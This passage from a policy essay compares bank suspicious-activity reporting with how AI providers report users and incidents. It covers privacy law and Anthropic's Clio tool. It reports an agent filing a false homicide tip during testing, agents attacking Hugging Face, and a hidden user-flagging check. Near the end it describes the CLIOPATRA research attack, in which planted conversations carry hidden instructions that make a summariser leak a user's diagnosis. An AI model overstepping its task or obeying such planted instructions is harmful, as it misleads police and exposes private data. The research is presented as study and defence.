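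O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not reported the account to the police because staff had not seen "credible and imminent planning" in the conversations. In the months before the letter, OpenAI had loosened its reporting criteria, so that a user no longer had to mention a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that the company would report the account if it found it today. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police.

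It is hard to judge whether the new standard works. OpenAI says its referrals help to disrupt violent plots, but Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company hasn't said how many led to an arrest, which countries they went to or how many it made in earlier quarters. OpenAI supported its statement with links to two news stories, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI about the farmer, and the FBI passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice.

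The farmer left custody on 13 August after 54 days, with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. He was therefore probably arrested around 20 June, in which case OpenAI's referral wasn't one of the 200. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. Those replies would help distinguish a man who wrote a violent story with ChatGPT's encouragement from one who ignored its warnings to stop, since both could have typed similar things.

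OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, with the first due in early 2027 and covering July to December 2026. It has promised "relevant data" but has not committed to particular figures. To show whether its standard is sensible, it would need to report at least how many accounts its staff reviewed, how many it referred, and what the police found.

The 200 referrals are few compared with OpenAI's other reporting. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child abuse material in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a quarter. US law requires providers to report such material when they find it, though not to search for it, and software can recognise known images. With a threat of violence, someone has to judge what the user meant, and as a result far fewer cases are referred.

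OpenAI still faces the pressure that Takáts's model describes. If it doesn't report a user who later kills someone, it faces public anger and perhaps lawsuits. If it reports a harmless user, the police visit that person and few people hear about it. OpenAI lets users appeal against bans, but its policy describes no appeal against a referral to the police. Two hundred reports in three months don't suggest that it is reporting too many users, but the number is likely to rise after each attack that a provider could have warned the police about, and there is no comparable pressure to reduce it.

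Providers can also respond to suspicious activity without reporting the user to the police. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI is giving ChatGPT the ability to end a chat with someone who seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Banks can similarly question a customer or decline a payment. These steps don't put anyone's name in a police file, so they suit doubtful cases better than a referral does.

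### Reports about a system

When OpenAI refers a user to the police, it reports what the user may be planning. New AI laws mostly require companies to report incidents involving their own models instead, such as the theft of a model or its escape from a test. These reports seldom need to name a user.

Companies also have different incentives for reporting users and reporting their own failures. A provider is tempted to report too many users because doing so protects it, but to underreport its own models' escapes because those reports may bring a fine, a lawsuit and bad publicity. Smaller fines and a fee for each report might improve reporting about users, but they would do little to make companies disclose their own failures, and the fee would discourage disclosure further.

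| Rule | Examples of what developers must report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Loss of control of a model that injures or kills someone; a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incidents of a similar kind | 72 hours | Signed in December 2025, applies from January 2027 |
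| EU, AI Act and its code of practice | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models, such as deaths or serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Duty in force since August 2025 |
| US Congress, FRONTIER Act | Unauthorised access to a model's weights; loss of control, even without harm | 72 hours | Introduced in July 2026 |

The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Deadlines under these rules generally start when the company learns of the incident or has good reason to believe it occurred. California's reports go to the state's emergency services office. New York placed its new AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks.

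Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four co-sponsors from both parties on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill grew out of a longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which had allowed 15 days for incident reports. It would cover any developer that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and would replace state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Its sponsors say this would affect the laws of California and New York and Illinois's SB 315, among others. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

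The bill would require developers to report a loss of control even if no one was hurt. An agent that leaves its test environment would arguably qualify. But the report would only have to include the date, why the incident qualifies and whether the company was using the model internally. Any further requirements would depend on later regulations. The office that receives the reports could not demand documents or testimony, so it would have trouble checking a vague or misleading account. Employees could report incidents in confidence, but the bill doesn't protect them if their employer finds out and fires them.

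Even a perfect reporting law of this kind wouldn't catch the fraudster who uses agents to write to 20,000 pensioners. If the agents do what the fraudster wants, there is no loss of control to report. Catching the fraudster would require a law about users, which would have to specify how much of everyone's activity providers must examine. If the government compels those searches, the law may run into constitutional limits.

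### A false murder tip and three deadlines

A mistake by one of Anthropic's models shows how little a short deadline can achieve. According to Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, the company was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 on 18 July 2026 by having it invent tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police page about unsolved murders, the model filled in the tip form for a real killing and claimed that it might have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

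Anthropic had told its Claude model not to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but it hadn't ruled out sending forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police system marked the false tip as spam, and no investigator received it. A false tip that reached investigators could have led them to pursue an innocent person.

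Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), and published an account two days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

The police were warned 81 days after the tip, and Anthropic was unaware of the tip for the first 72 of those days. If a 72-hour deadline had started when the company found the tip, the police would have heard by 1 October, six days earlier than they did. Anthropic took nine days, which would have met a 15-day deadline or the 30-day deadline that banks have for filing a SAR. None of these deadlines would have shortened the 72 days before the company found the tip.

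A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident can even reward the company for not looking. Lawmakers could instead require companies to review the logs of certain risky activity within a set time. For tests on the live internet, a week seems reasonable. If Anthropic had reviewed this log within a week and reported within 72 hours, the police would have known by 28 July. The log existed on the night of the test, so the company would not have needed to collect any new data.

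Such a review also would not intrude on customers' privacy, because the agent was working for Anthropic. A company can examine every step of its own agents' tests without reading customers' messages, although the logs may contain personal details from the web pages the agents visit. Such testing is one of the few settings where monitoring can be nearly complete without becoming mass surveillance.

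It's doubtful that the new laws would have covered the tip. California's law probably wouldn't apply, because nobody was hurt and the danger was far from catastrophic. The FRONTIER Act might apply if sending a form that the instructions didn't forbid counts as a loss of control, but that is a stretch. An incident report would also have gone to an AI regulator rather than to the Philadelphia detectives who needed the warning. Hugging Face needed the same kind of warning in July. A useful rule would require companies to warn anyone their agents have affected, even when the incident is too small to concern a regulator.

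### Writing a rule that doesn't reward defensive reports

For reports about users, the simplest protection against defensive filing is to judge a provider by its whole system. A regulator could penalise a provider that ignores its alerts for months, but not one whose trained staff reviewed a case and made a reasonable decision that turned out badly. This would lower the expected fine for an honest mistake. Legislators should write this rule into law beforehand, because it would be hard to maintain after a massacre, when the public wants to know why nobody called the police.

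The law could also limit compulsory reports to a short list of serious dangers, such as a credible plan to kill someone. A duty to report anything "suspicious" encourages providers to report whatever they can't explain. With a short list, a provider would break no rule by not reporting an odd but unlisted conversation.

A fee would discourage weak reports, but charging someone to warn the police about a possible murder looks perverse, and a small provider might hesitate to report a genuine threat. Alternatively, providers could be required to state how likely they think the danger is. Takáts's problem arises partly because a 50% suspicion and a 0.5% one look the same in a report. With estimates, the police could start with the most serious cases. A nervous provider might call everything 50%, but the police could check over time whether about half of those reports turned out to be right. This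 check requires the police to tell providers what they found, which they seldom do for banks.

A filing cost matters more when AI makes reports cheap to draft. If an agent can draft a report for $1 instead of $100, and the expected fine stays at $10,000, a provider following Takáts's rule would report anything more than 0.01% likely to be criminal, including all 11,100 transactions in the three-group example. Requiring an employee to read the relevant conversation and sign the report would restore some of the cost. It would also make it more likely that someone notices when a user was joking, writing a novel or having a bad day.

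Reports about systems need the opposite treatment, because companies have to be persuaded to admit their failures. Aviation has had some success by usually not punishing pilots who promptly report their own near misses, so the authorities hear about problems before anyone is killed. A similar rule for AI companies could reduce penalties for incidents they find and report quickly, but not for incidents they hide. It would probably have to exclude deliberate wrongdoing, as aviation's does. Otherwise a company could knowingly run a dangerous test and escape punishment by reporting the result.

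## Stored records, searches and the right to privacy

The currency transaction report (CTR) on the restaurant owner's $11,500 stays in FinCEN's database after the bank has finished with it. Whether it harms her depends on how long the government keeps it, who can look her up and for what purpose, and whether she finds out. An agent's activity log raises the same questions and can reveal much more about her than a cash deposit.

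### Sixty-four million searches

Of the 63.9 million searches that government users ran in fiscal year 2025, only 2.52 million went through FinCEN's own search tool, which is open to 464 agencies. The other 61.38 million, or 96%, came from what FinCEN calls "certain federal partners", which have the data built into their own systems.

The tax investigators at IRS-CI ran over 3.9 million searches, more than all the users of FinCEN's tool combined. They opened roughly 2,350 investigations that year, or about one for every 1,660 searches. Software probably ran most of the searches by checking long lists of names. An investigator who types in a name has to decide there is some reason to look, but when software checks a list, nobody makes that decision for each person on it.

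FinCEN also offers a much narrower search, under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act. An agency has to name someone whom it reasonably suspects, on credible evidence, of terrorism or money laundering. FinCEN sends the name to banks and other firms, which check their own records and report any match. Agencies made 1,065 of these requests in fiscal year 2025, covering 6,883 people or companies, and received 64,259 matches. Other customers' records stay at the bank. But the suspect's name goes to nearly 14,000 institutions, some of which may decide they don't want this person as a customer.

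A US bank must keep its copy of a CTR or a suspicious activity report (SAR) for at least five years. FinCEN's annual review mentions no date for deleting the government's copy. EU law also sets a maximum. Banks must generally delete a customer's records five years after the relationship ends, although member states can allow up to five more.

### Who tells the customer

The restaurant owner probably knows about the CTR, because the teller asked for her driving licence. The law forbids the bank to tell her about a SAR, and agencies don't tell her when they search for her name.

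The Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978 generally requires the federal government to notify people when it obtains their records from a bank, but it doesn't cover reports that banks must file. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, blames the act's long list of exceptions for much of the growth in financial surveillance since then.

The government might not always give notice when the act requires it. On 10 August 2026, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to investigate, according to *Congress wants answers on agency surveillance of Americans’ bank accounts* by Coin Center, a cryptocurrency policy group that supports the request. The Justice Department had told one of the four, Senator Ron Wyden, that it could not meaningfully show that it complied.

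The letter also alleges that FinCEN and the FBI may have used informal "SAR directives", which would describe a type of customer and encourage banks to report anyone who fits. This would let the agencies avoid section 314(a), which requires them to name a suspect. GAO has not yet tested the allegation, but an AI provider could easily receive a similar request, such as one to report everyone whose agent has looked up border crossings.

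### From *Shultz* to *Chatrie*

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. In a criminal investigation, the police usually need a warrant to search, which a judge should grant only if there is good reason to expect evidence of a crime. For fifty years, the Supreme Court has been deciding how far the amendment protects records that companies hold about their customers.

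In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act. It held that making a bank keep records was not a search, because the government still needed legal process, such as a subpoena, to see them. It also rejected the banks' own objections to reporting large cash transactions. It did not decide whether the reports violated customers' rights, because none of the customers in the case had shown that their transactions were large enough to be reported.

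Two justices in the majority, Lewis Powell and Harry Blackmun, warned that a significant extension of the reporting rules "would pose substantial and difficult constitutional questions". Anthony argues that inflation has since produced such an extension without a vote. A federal court in Texas blocked FinCEN's order for reports on cash transfers of $200 or more near the Mexican border with an injunction, finding that the order "likely violates the Fourth Amendment". One small business had expected to go from nine reports a week to 50,000. FinCEN later reissued the order with a $1,000 threshold.

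In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that a bank depositor had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cheques and deposit slips, because he had given the information to the bank voluntarily and taken the risk that the bank would pass it on. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. In 1979 the Court applied it to the phone numbers people dial.

The Court declined to extend the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The police had obtained a week of records showing which phone masts a robbery suspect's phone had used. The Court held that this was a search, because the records revealed far more than a cheque does and nobody who carries a phone can avoid creating them. *Miller* still applied to bank records.

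On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to data that users had agreed to share, in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating a robbery at a credit union in Virginia had a warrant but no suspect, and asked Google which phones had been within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google first provided location data without names for 19 users, then more data for nine of them, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

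The government argued that two hours of location data was too little to count as a search, and that Chatrie had chosen to switch the feature on. The Court rejected both arguments by six votes to three. It held that the amendment applies no matter how little data the police obtain, and that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". It also compared the location records to emails, documents and photographs, which people regard as their own even when Google stores them.

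The Court left open whether the warrant itself was valid. According to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026), the police first wanted unlimited data on all 19 users and narrowed the request to nine only because Google insisted. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether the police can write a valid warrant of this kind.

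That uncertainty matters for agents because investigators will often know what an agent did before they know whose it was. If a pensioner loses her savings, they may ask a provider for every account whose agent messaged her. The provider would have to search all its customers' records to find one customer, but it would reveal much less if it handed over only the matching account.

### How the rulings apply to an agent's log

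Before *Chatrie*, de Mello Barreto drew three factors from *Carpenter* and applied them to AI records. The first is how revealing the information is. Location data suggests whom someone visits, but people can tell an AI system directly what they think of those they visit.

The second factor is the breadth of the records. Like location data, a provider's logs cover everyone who uses the service and let the police look back to a time before they suspected anyone. An agent that works for months across someone's email, shopping and calendar produces an especially broad record.

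The third factor is whether collection is inescapable and automatic. De Mello Barreto thought in March 2025 that this was the weakest argument for protecting AI records, because people type their questions deliberately. The argument is stronger for agents, because the restaurant owner might type one sentence and her agent then adds hundreds of steps to the log without her doing anything more. *Chatrie* strengthens it further, because the Court refused to treat switching on a feature as consent to government access.

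The prediction isn't certain. Fallon reports that shortly before *Chatrie*, Pennsylvania's highest court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches. An instruction to an agent looks a lot like a search query. However, the EFF, a digital rights group, argues that a chat thread can be as intimate as a diary and that the police should need a warrant to read it.

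Investigators already seek records of people's AI chats. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* describes cases in which they found chats on a suspect's phone and others in which they sought them from the AI company. The first known federal warrant to OpenAI for a user's ChatGPT history became public in Maine in the autumn of 2025, according to Best Lawyers. When police get a warrant, they avoid a dispute over whether they needed one.

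The protection may also depend on whom the police ask. They probably need a warrant under *Chatrie* to get the log of the restaurant owner's $640 order from the provider, but *Miller* still applies if they ask her bank for the payment record. It is less clear how well the wholesaler's record of what she bought is protected. Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented in *Chatrie*, warned that the majority's reasoning might eventually protect Amazon purchases and Venmo payments. Until a court decides whether such records are protected, investigators can often learn roughly what an agent did from the businesses it dealt with, without seeing its log.

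### A duty to report without a duty to search

The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government. If a provider reads its customers' logs to stop fraud and then tells the police what it found, the government has not conducted a search. But if the government requires the provider to search the logs, or encourages it strongly enough, a court may treat the provider's search as the government's own.

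The law on child abuse images, section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code, avoids this problem because it requires companies to report but not to search. Courts have upheld this arrangement. In *United States v. Rosenow*, a federal appeals court explained that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching", because companies can choose not to search their users' data.

AML rules, by contrast, require banks to monitor their customers' transactions as well as report suspicious ones. This requirement has survived largely because, under *Miller*, customers have no constitutional right to privacy in those records. If courts decide that agents' logs are more like email, a law that copied the banking rules couldn't rely on *Miller*. Congress could probably still require providers to report certain dangers they come across, but making them read every customer's log would be much harder to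 defend.

If a rule only requires companies to report what they find, they can avoid it by not looking. De Mello Barreto gives the example of Meta, which reports abuse images it finds on public Facebook feeds but can't see the contents of encrypted WhatsApp messages. AI companies could likewise move models onto users' devices, or develop ways to run them on encrypted data. Either change would protect honest users' privacy but leave the provider with nothing to report.

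Informal pressure could also undermine the distinction between private and government searches. If an agency sends providers a description of suspicious customers and praises those that report the most matches, the providers' freedom to refuse is only nominal. A defendant could then argue that the search was really the government's, but would first have to find out about the request.

### The European test

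EU law has no equivalent of the third-party doctrine. The Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data even when a company holds it, and a law that interferes with this right must be necessary and proportionate. The law has to serve a legitimate aim, go no further than that aim requires, and achieve enough to justify the intrusion. The Court of Justice developed this test in a series of rulings on laws that required phone and internet companies to store data about their customers' communications.

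| Ruling | What the court decided |
|---|---|
| *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) | Struck down a directive that made companies keep everyone's traffic and location data for between six months and two years |
| *Tele2 Sverige* (2016) | Countries may not require companies to keep all such data to fight crime. They may target particular groups or places to fight serious crime, and a court or independent body must normally approve access first |
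| *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) | Countries may require general storage for a limited time if they face a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable |
| *La Quadrature du Net* (2024) | Countries may require general storage of internet addresses to fight ordinary crime, if strict separation from other data prevents precise conclusions about private lives |

A duty to store every agent's log in case the police need it would probably fail this test. One of the court's main objections to the directive in the 2014 case was that it covered everyone, including people with no connection to crime. The directive did leave out the content of calls and messages, which the court took into account, but an agent's log consists largely of content. A law that required providers to keep only a list of agent identifiers and times would be more likely to meet the test, although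 the list could still show which clinics and lawyers someone's agent had contacted.

The EU's AI Act is narrower, applying its logging duties to AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. These systems must automatically record events that help identify risks. The provider and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Regulators can obtain logs from the provider with a reasoned request, so they don't need a central database.

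These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments agreed in 2026 delayed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules. They would cover an agent that picks job candidates, but almost certainly not the restaurant owner's shopping agent. Six months of logs may not be enough to reveal a bias that emerges over several rounds of hiring. A company can keep the logs for longer, but EU data protection law requires it to have a reason.

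### The privacy case against bank monitoring

Anthony's main complaint is that banks report people whom nobody suspects. He told Congress that financial firms file 28.7 million reports a year, at an estimated cost of $59 billion, and that these led to only 275 investigations by IRS-CI. The comparison is unfair because it sets reports available to every agency against one agency's new cases. In a Cato survey he cites, 83% of Americans said the government should need a warrant to see their financial records, but the survey doesn't show how many would still think so if requiring a warrant made fraud harder to solve.

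He is more convincing about the missing evidence. A 2020 law required the government to publish how often the reports lead to investigations, arrests and convictions. Anthony testified in May 2026 that the government still had not done so. FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, said that reports from the border order would help investigate powerful criminal networks, but she could not tell Congress how many criminals had been caught because of the order.

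Another objection is that the public may accept a database for one purpose and then have little say over the next. According to Anthony, the aims of the regime have shifted from tax evasion to drugs, then terrorism, and more recently towards fraud and immigration. A record that seemed harmless when the bank filed it could become dangerous for someone whose immigration status is in doubt. Investigators could reasonably reply that a payment record stays just as accurate when the crime changes, and that fraud victims benefit.

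Customers can also lose their accounts without learning why. Anthony says some banks left towns near the southern border because frequent cross-border payments made customers there expensive to monitor. Johnson (2024), of the libertarian law firm Institute for Justice, invited people whose banks had closed their accounts to come forward for a possible lawsuit. Banks may discuss the facts behind a closure, but the regulators' September 2026 statement doesn't require them to explain it.

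*Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* describes a problem that anyone monitoring agents would recognize. Suppose a customer makes a lawful payment in one country, and the bank's software in another country raises her risk score because of the people she deals with. A branch in a third country then sees the score and delays her next payment. She has done nothing unusual, and there may be no single decision she can challenge. EU law offers some help. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, about a German credit-scoring company, the Court of Justice held that a score can itself count as an automated decision if others rely on it heavily.

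Banks can't stop looking for patterns, because money launderers make each payment look ordinary. Structuring, for example, is visible only when someone compares several deposits. The argument is therefore more about what a bank may do when it finds a pattern. Asking the customer a question seems fair, but the bank should close her account or pass her score to other branches only if a person finds something she actually did.

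In response to concerns about misuse, FinCEN says that it allows access only for official duties and that it trained 15,300 users in fiscal year 2025. Investigators surveyed also said they value the data highly. None of this shows how often someone looks up a neighbour or a former partner. FinCEN could address that question by publishing how many searches it audited and how many were improper.

### A hidden check in Claude Code

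Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, secretly checked for signs that some of its users were in China. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* reports that the check had been in the program since version 2.1.91, released on 2 April 2026. The check became public around the start of July.

The check applied to people who connected through a proxy, a server that passes on their traffic. The program checked whether the computer's clock was set to a Chinese time zone, and whether the proxy's address contained a Chinese domain or pointed to a Chinese AI lab. It then hid the results in the system prompt, the background instructions that accompany a user's request to the model, by changing the date format and swapping the apostrophe in "Today's date is" for a near-identical character. Users were unlikely to notice, but Anthropic could read the results. The release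 notes did not mention the check, and Anthropic had scrambled the code to make the check harder to find.

The Decoder and eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic’s Anti-Surveillance Stance* (2026) both report that an outsider found code Anthropic had not disclosed. The Decoder credits a Reddit user, while eDiscovery Today, quoting Ars Technica, credits a web developer known as Thereallo.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to its models in China, for what it calls national security reasons. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* says that Chinese labs get around this through resellers and use the models' answers to train their own. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, described the check as an experiment from March meant to counter such reselling and copying. He said the team had since introduced stronger protections and had been meaning to remove it. Anthropic then withdrew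 the check.

The check involved very little data. A time zone and a few facts about a proxy reveal much less than a log of someone's code. The objection is that Anthropic hid the check and used it to flag people for where they seemed to be. Many developers in China use Claude through foreign phone numbers and bank cards. They are breaking Anthropic's access rules, but most are presumably writing ordinary software. The Reddit user also pointed out that a skilled attacker could easily evade the check, so it may have worked best on the people Anthropic had least reason to worry about.

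Anthropic could argue that announcing the check would have made it useless, and bank regulators give a similar reason for keeping SARs secret. But the law requiring SARs is public, so customers know that their bank watches for suspicious payments even if they never learn about a particular report. Anthropic could likewise have told users that Claude Code looked for signs of access from China without revealing which apostrophe to watch.

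### Limits on keeping and using agents' logs

De Mello Barreto's proposals for AI monitoring would limit what happens to data after a provider collects it. Besides the narrow scanning and deletion dates described earlier, he suggests barring the police from using the data except to prevent catastrophic harm. If a provider looking for weapon-makers came across a tax evader, the police could not use what it found. Independent boards would check whether the monitoring was expanding, and people could sue if someone improperly accessed or shared their data.

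The ban on other uses directly addresses Anthony's complaint about shifting purposes, but it would be difficult to keep. Sooner or later a provider scanning for weapons will find evidence of a murder, and few politicians will want to defend withholding it from the police. A short list of exceptions, written in advance and requiring a warrant, would probably last longer than an absolute ban.

In practice, people can't sue over a search they never hear about. In *Tele2 Sverige*, the EU's Court of Justice required authorities to notify the people affected once doing so could no longer harm the investigation. An American law on agents' logs could require the same, perhaps with a fixed deadline for the police to either notify the person or ask a judge for more time.

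Others would rather prevent the data from accumulating. Frischmann and Schneier (2026), in *Data Minimization is Imperative for the Age of AI Agents*, want a law that lets AI companies collect and use only what is strictly necessary for a task the user has specified and authorised. Any exception would require demonstrably informed consent, and a few clicks on a notice would not count. They don't expect the market to produce such limits, because companies profit from personal data. Law firms, hospitals and banks already negotiate these limits for the agents they use, while consumers have to give personal agents access to everything.

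They also argue that the rule would make agents safer. An agent that needs permission for each kind of task has less freedom to do something nobody asked for, and thieves can't steal data that a company has deleted.

Their rule would conflict with much of the monitoring described so far. An agent can order flour without its provider comparing phone numbers across two million accounts. Read literally, the rule would therefore forbid the search that exposed the fraudster's fifty accounts unless every customer gave informed consent, which the fraudster would refuse. A workable law would need a separate exception for preventing serious abuse, with its own limits on what providers may collect and how long they may keep it.

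Where a company stores its records affects what it can give the police. In July 2025, a year before *Chatrie*, Google moved its users' location histories from its own servers to their devices. It says that it can no longer answer the kind of warrant that led the police to Chatrie. The change protects innocent people near a crime scene as well as the robber.

Deleting logs early can have the same effect. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false murder tip in its test logs. If a rule had required it to delete them after 30 days, the evidence would have been gone before anyone looked. But those logs recorded Anthropic's own agent, so keeping them for a year or more would intrude on few people. A provider could delete ordinary customers' logs after a few weeks and keep only those that a reviewer had flagged or a judge had ordered it to preserve.

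## Finding patterns without collecting everyone's records

Instead of deleting records early, companies can keep them and share only limited results. Investigators can send a name to every company and ask which ones have dealt with that person. A provider can publish statistics about what its users do, or several companies can compare encrypted lists. Companies still have to hold the records and use software to search them, but outsiders learn much less than they would from a central database.

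### One name, 14,000 institutions

When investigators suspect someone of laundering money but don't know where that person banks, Section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets them send the name to banks through FinCEN. eCFR's *Special Information Sharing Procedures To Deter Money Laundering and Terrorist Activity* requires the investigating agency to certify its suspicion in writing and supply details such as a date of birth, so that banks can tell the suspect from others with the same name. In money-laundering cases, the agency must also certify that the matter is significant and that ordinary methods have failed, according to FinCEN's *Supporting Statement*.

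FinCEN posts new names on a secure portal every two weeks. Each institution searches for accounts that each person named held in the past year, and for certain other transactions in the past six months. If it finds a match, it has two weeks to report it by ticking a box beside the person's name. FinCEN (2025) tells institutions not to reply if they find nothing. A match is only a lead, so investigators still need a subpoena or other legal process to get the person's bank statements.

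The 6,883 names sent out in fiscal year 2025 produced about nine matches each. If every name went to every institution, the institutions ran about 96 million searches, and about one in 1,500 found a match.

The rule lets institutions use a request to decide whether to keep the man as a customer, but doesn't require them to act on it. Investigators certify their own evidence, and no judge reviews it. When FinCEN asked for comments in 2025, one person wanted a warrant requirement. Six of the eight organisations that commented wanted more identifying details in each request, because common names cause false matches. More details would spare innocent people who share the suspect's name, but would also spread the suspect's personal information further.

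FinCEN estimates that institutions spend about $67 million a year on these searches. It assumes that each name takes four minutes and that institutions receive 116 requests a year with five names each. That makes 580 names, about a twelfth of the number of names FinCEN reported for fiscal year 2025. The estimate is probably too low, though the real cost may not be twelve times higher because software does most of the searching.

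### Asking about an agent

A similar system could search for an agent identifier. Suppose a pensioner shows the police a fraudulent message with a signed identifier attached. The police can trace the signature to the provider, so they don't need to ask anyone else who runs the agent. They may still want to know which other businesses the agent has dealt with. An authority could send the identifier to shops, banks and email services. Each would search its last six months of records and reply only if it found the identifier, giving the date and the kind of action.

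An identifier would work better than a name in some respects. Two agents wouldn't share one by coincidence, and a shop that received it would learn nothing about the person behind the agent. But the search works only if the agent shows the same identifier everywhere, which would reduce honest customers' privacy. A provider could avoid this problem by giving the agent a different label for each shop and keeping a list of the labels. With a court order, the police could get the labels for one suspected agent and send each shop only the label that shop had received.

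If a fraudster's agents carry no identifier, the police could instead send providers the phone number from the message. Each provider would have to search what its customers' agents had written, so after *Chatrie* the police would probably need a warrant. The search might also find a victim's agent that had looked up the number to check whether it was genuine.

### How Clio summarises conversations

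Sending out a name or a phone number requires investigators to know what they are looking for. Clio, Anthropic's tool for summarising what its users do, can find uses that nobody had thought to look for. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described how it works:

1. **Extract.** A Claude model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wants done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
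2. **Group.** Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups answers whose numbers are close together.
3. **Drop small groups.** A group must contain a minimum number of conversations and of separate accounts.
4. **Describe.** A model reads a sample of the answers in each group and writes a title and short description, again without private details.
5. **Check.** Another model reads the descriptions and removes any that still contain private information.

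If the restaurant owner asks for help with overdue rent, her conversation might be one of several hundred grouped under the title "negotiate with landlords". An analyst would see the title and the number of conversations, but not the conversation itself.

In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right broad topic. Tamkin and colleagues also checked its output from 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final descriptions. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that rate, ten million would cost roughly $4,900, though agent sessions could cost more because they can be much longer than chats.

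The same steps prevent Clio from identifying a lone offender. Someone planning a poisoning would either be in a group that Clio discards as too small or be placed in a large one about household chemicals. Tamkin and colleagues list missing rare behaviour, even when it is "possibly very consequential", as one of the system's fundamental limits.

A provider has to identify accounts to ban them, and the private version of Clio is designed to make that impossible. Anthropic therefore runs Clio without some of its protections in safety investigations. It then keeps small groups and descriptions that contain private information, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to accounts. This is how Anthropic found a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke its rules.

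### Letting outsiders ask the questions

Clio is now called Anthropic Insights. In 2026, research groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR each used it to study roughly 250,000 conversations. Anthropic believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's usage data. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), the researchers chose the questions and received only categories and counts.

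Mistakes were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. A model required to find a problem in every conversation will report one, even if it is trivial. The researchers first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, where they could check the answers. Some questions that worked there still produced misleading categories when applied to Claude users' conversations. Anthropic also reviewed every description by hand before release, which slowed the work.

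Outside researchers had to trust Anthropic to run their questions properly, and users had to trust it with the original conversations. To test what the published results revealed, Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify someone. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that the team identified no users but linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially.

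Subtraction can reveal small counts that a summary leaves out. If 70% of a group of 100 conversations are rated "low" frustration and 29% "medium", the remaining one must be "high". Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person.

### Forty-nine planted conversations

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio that they ran themselves. Suppose an attacker knows a man's age and one symptom, knows he has discussed them with Claude, and wants to learn his diagnosis. If Clio drops groups of fewer than 50 conversations, the attacker plants 49 that mention the same age, gender and symptom. If the man's conversation joins them, the group reaches 50 and Clio describes it. The planted conversations also contain hidden instructions for the model to include the diagnosis in its description.

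The test used 100 invented medical conversations mixed with 1,000 real ones from WildChat. When the copy ran on Claude models, the best version of the attack identified the disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for guessing from the known details alone. A more cautious version answered in only 17% of cases but was always right, which is more worrying because the attacker knows which answers to believe.

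The attack worked less often on larger collections. With 100,000 conversations and five known symptoms, the cautious version answered in 2% of cases, again without a mistake. Across four families of models, the automatic privacy check flagged none of the 163 descriptions that had revealed a disease, and it gave more than half of them the best possible privacy score. OpenAI's comparable system sorts conversations under fixed labels, which leaves less room for planted instructions, but Annamalai and colleagues didn't test it.

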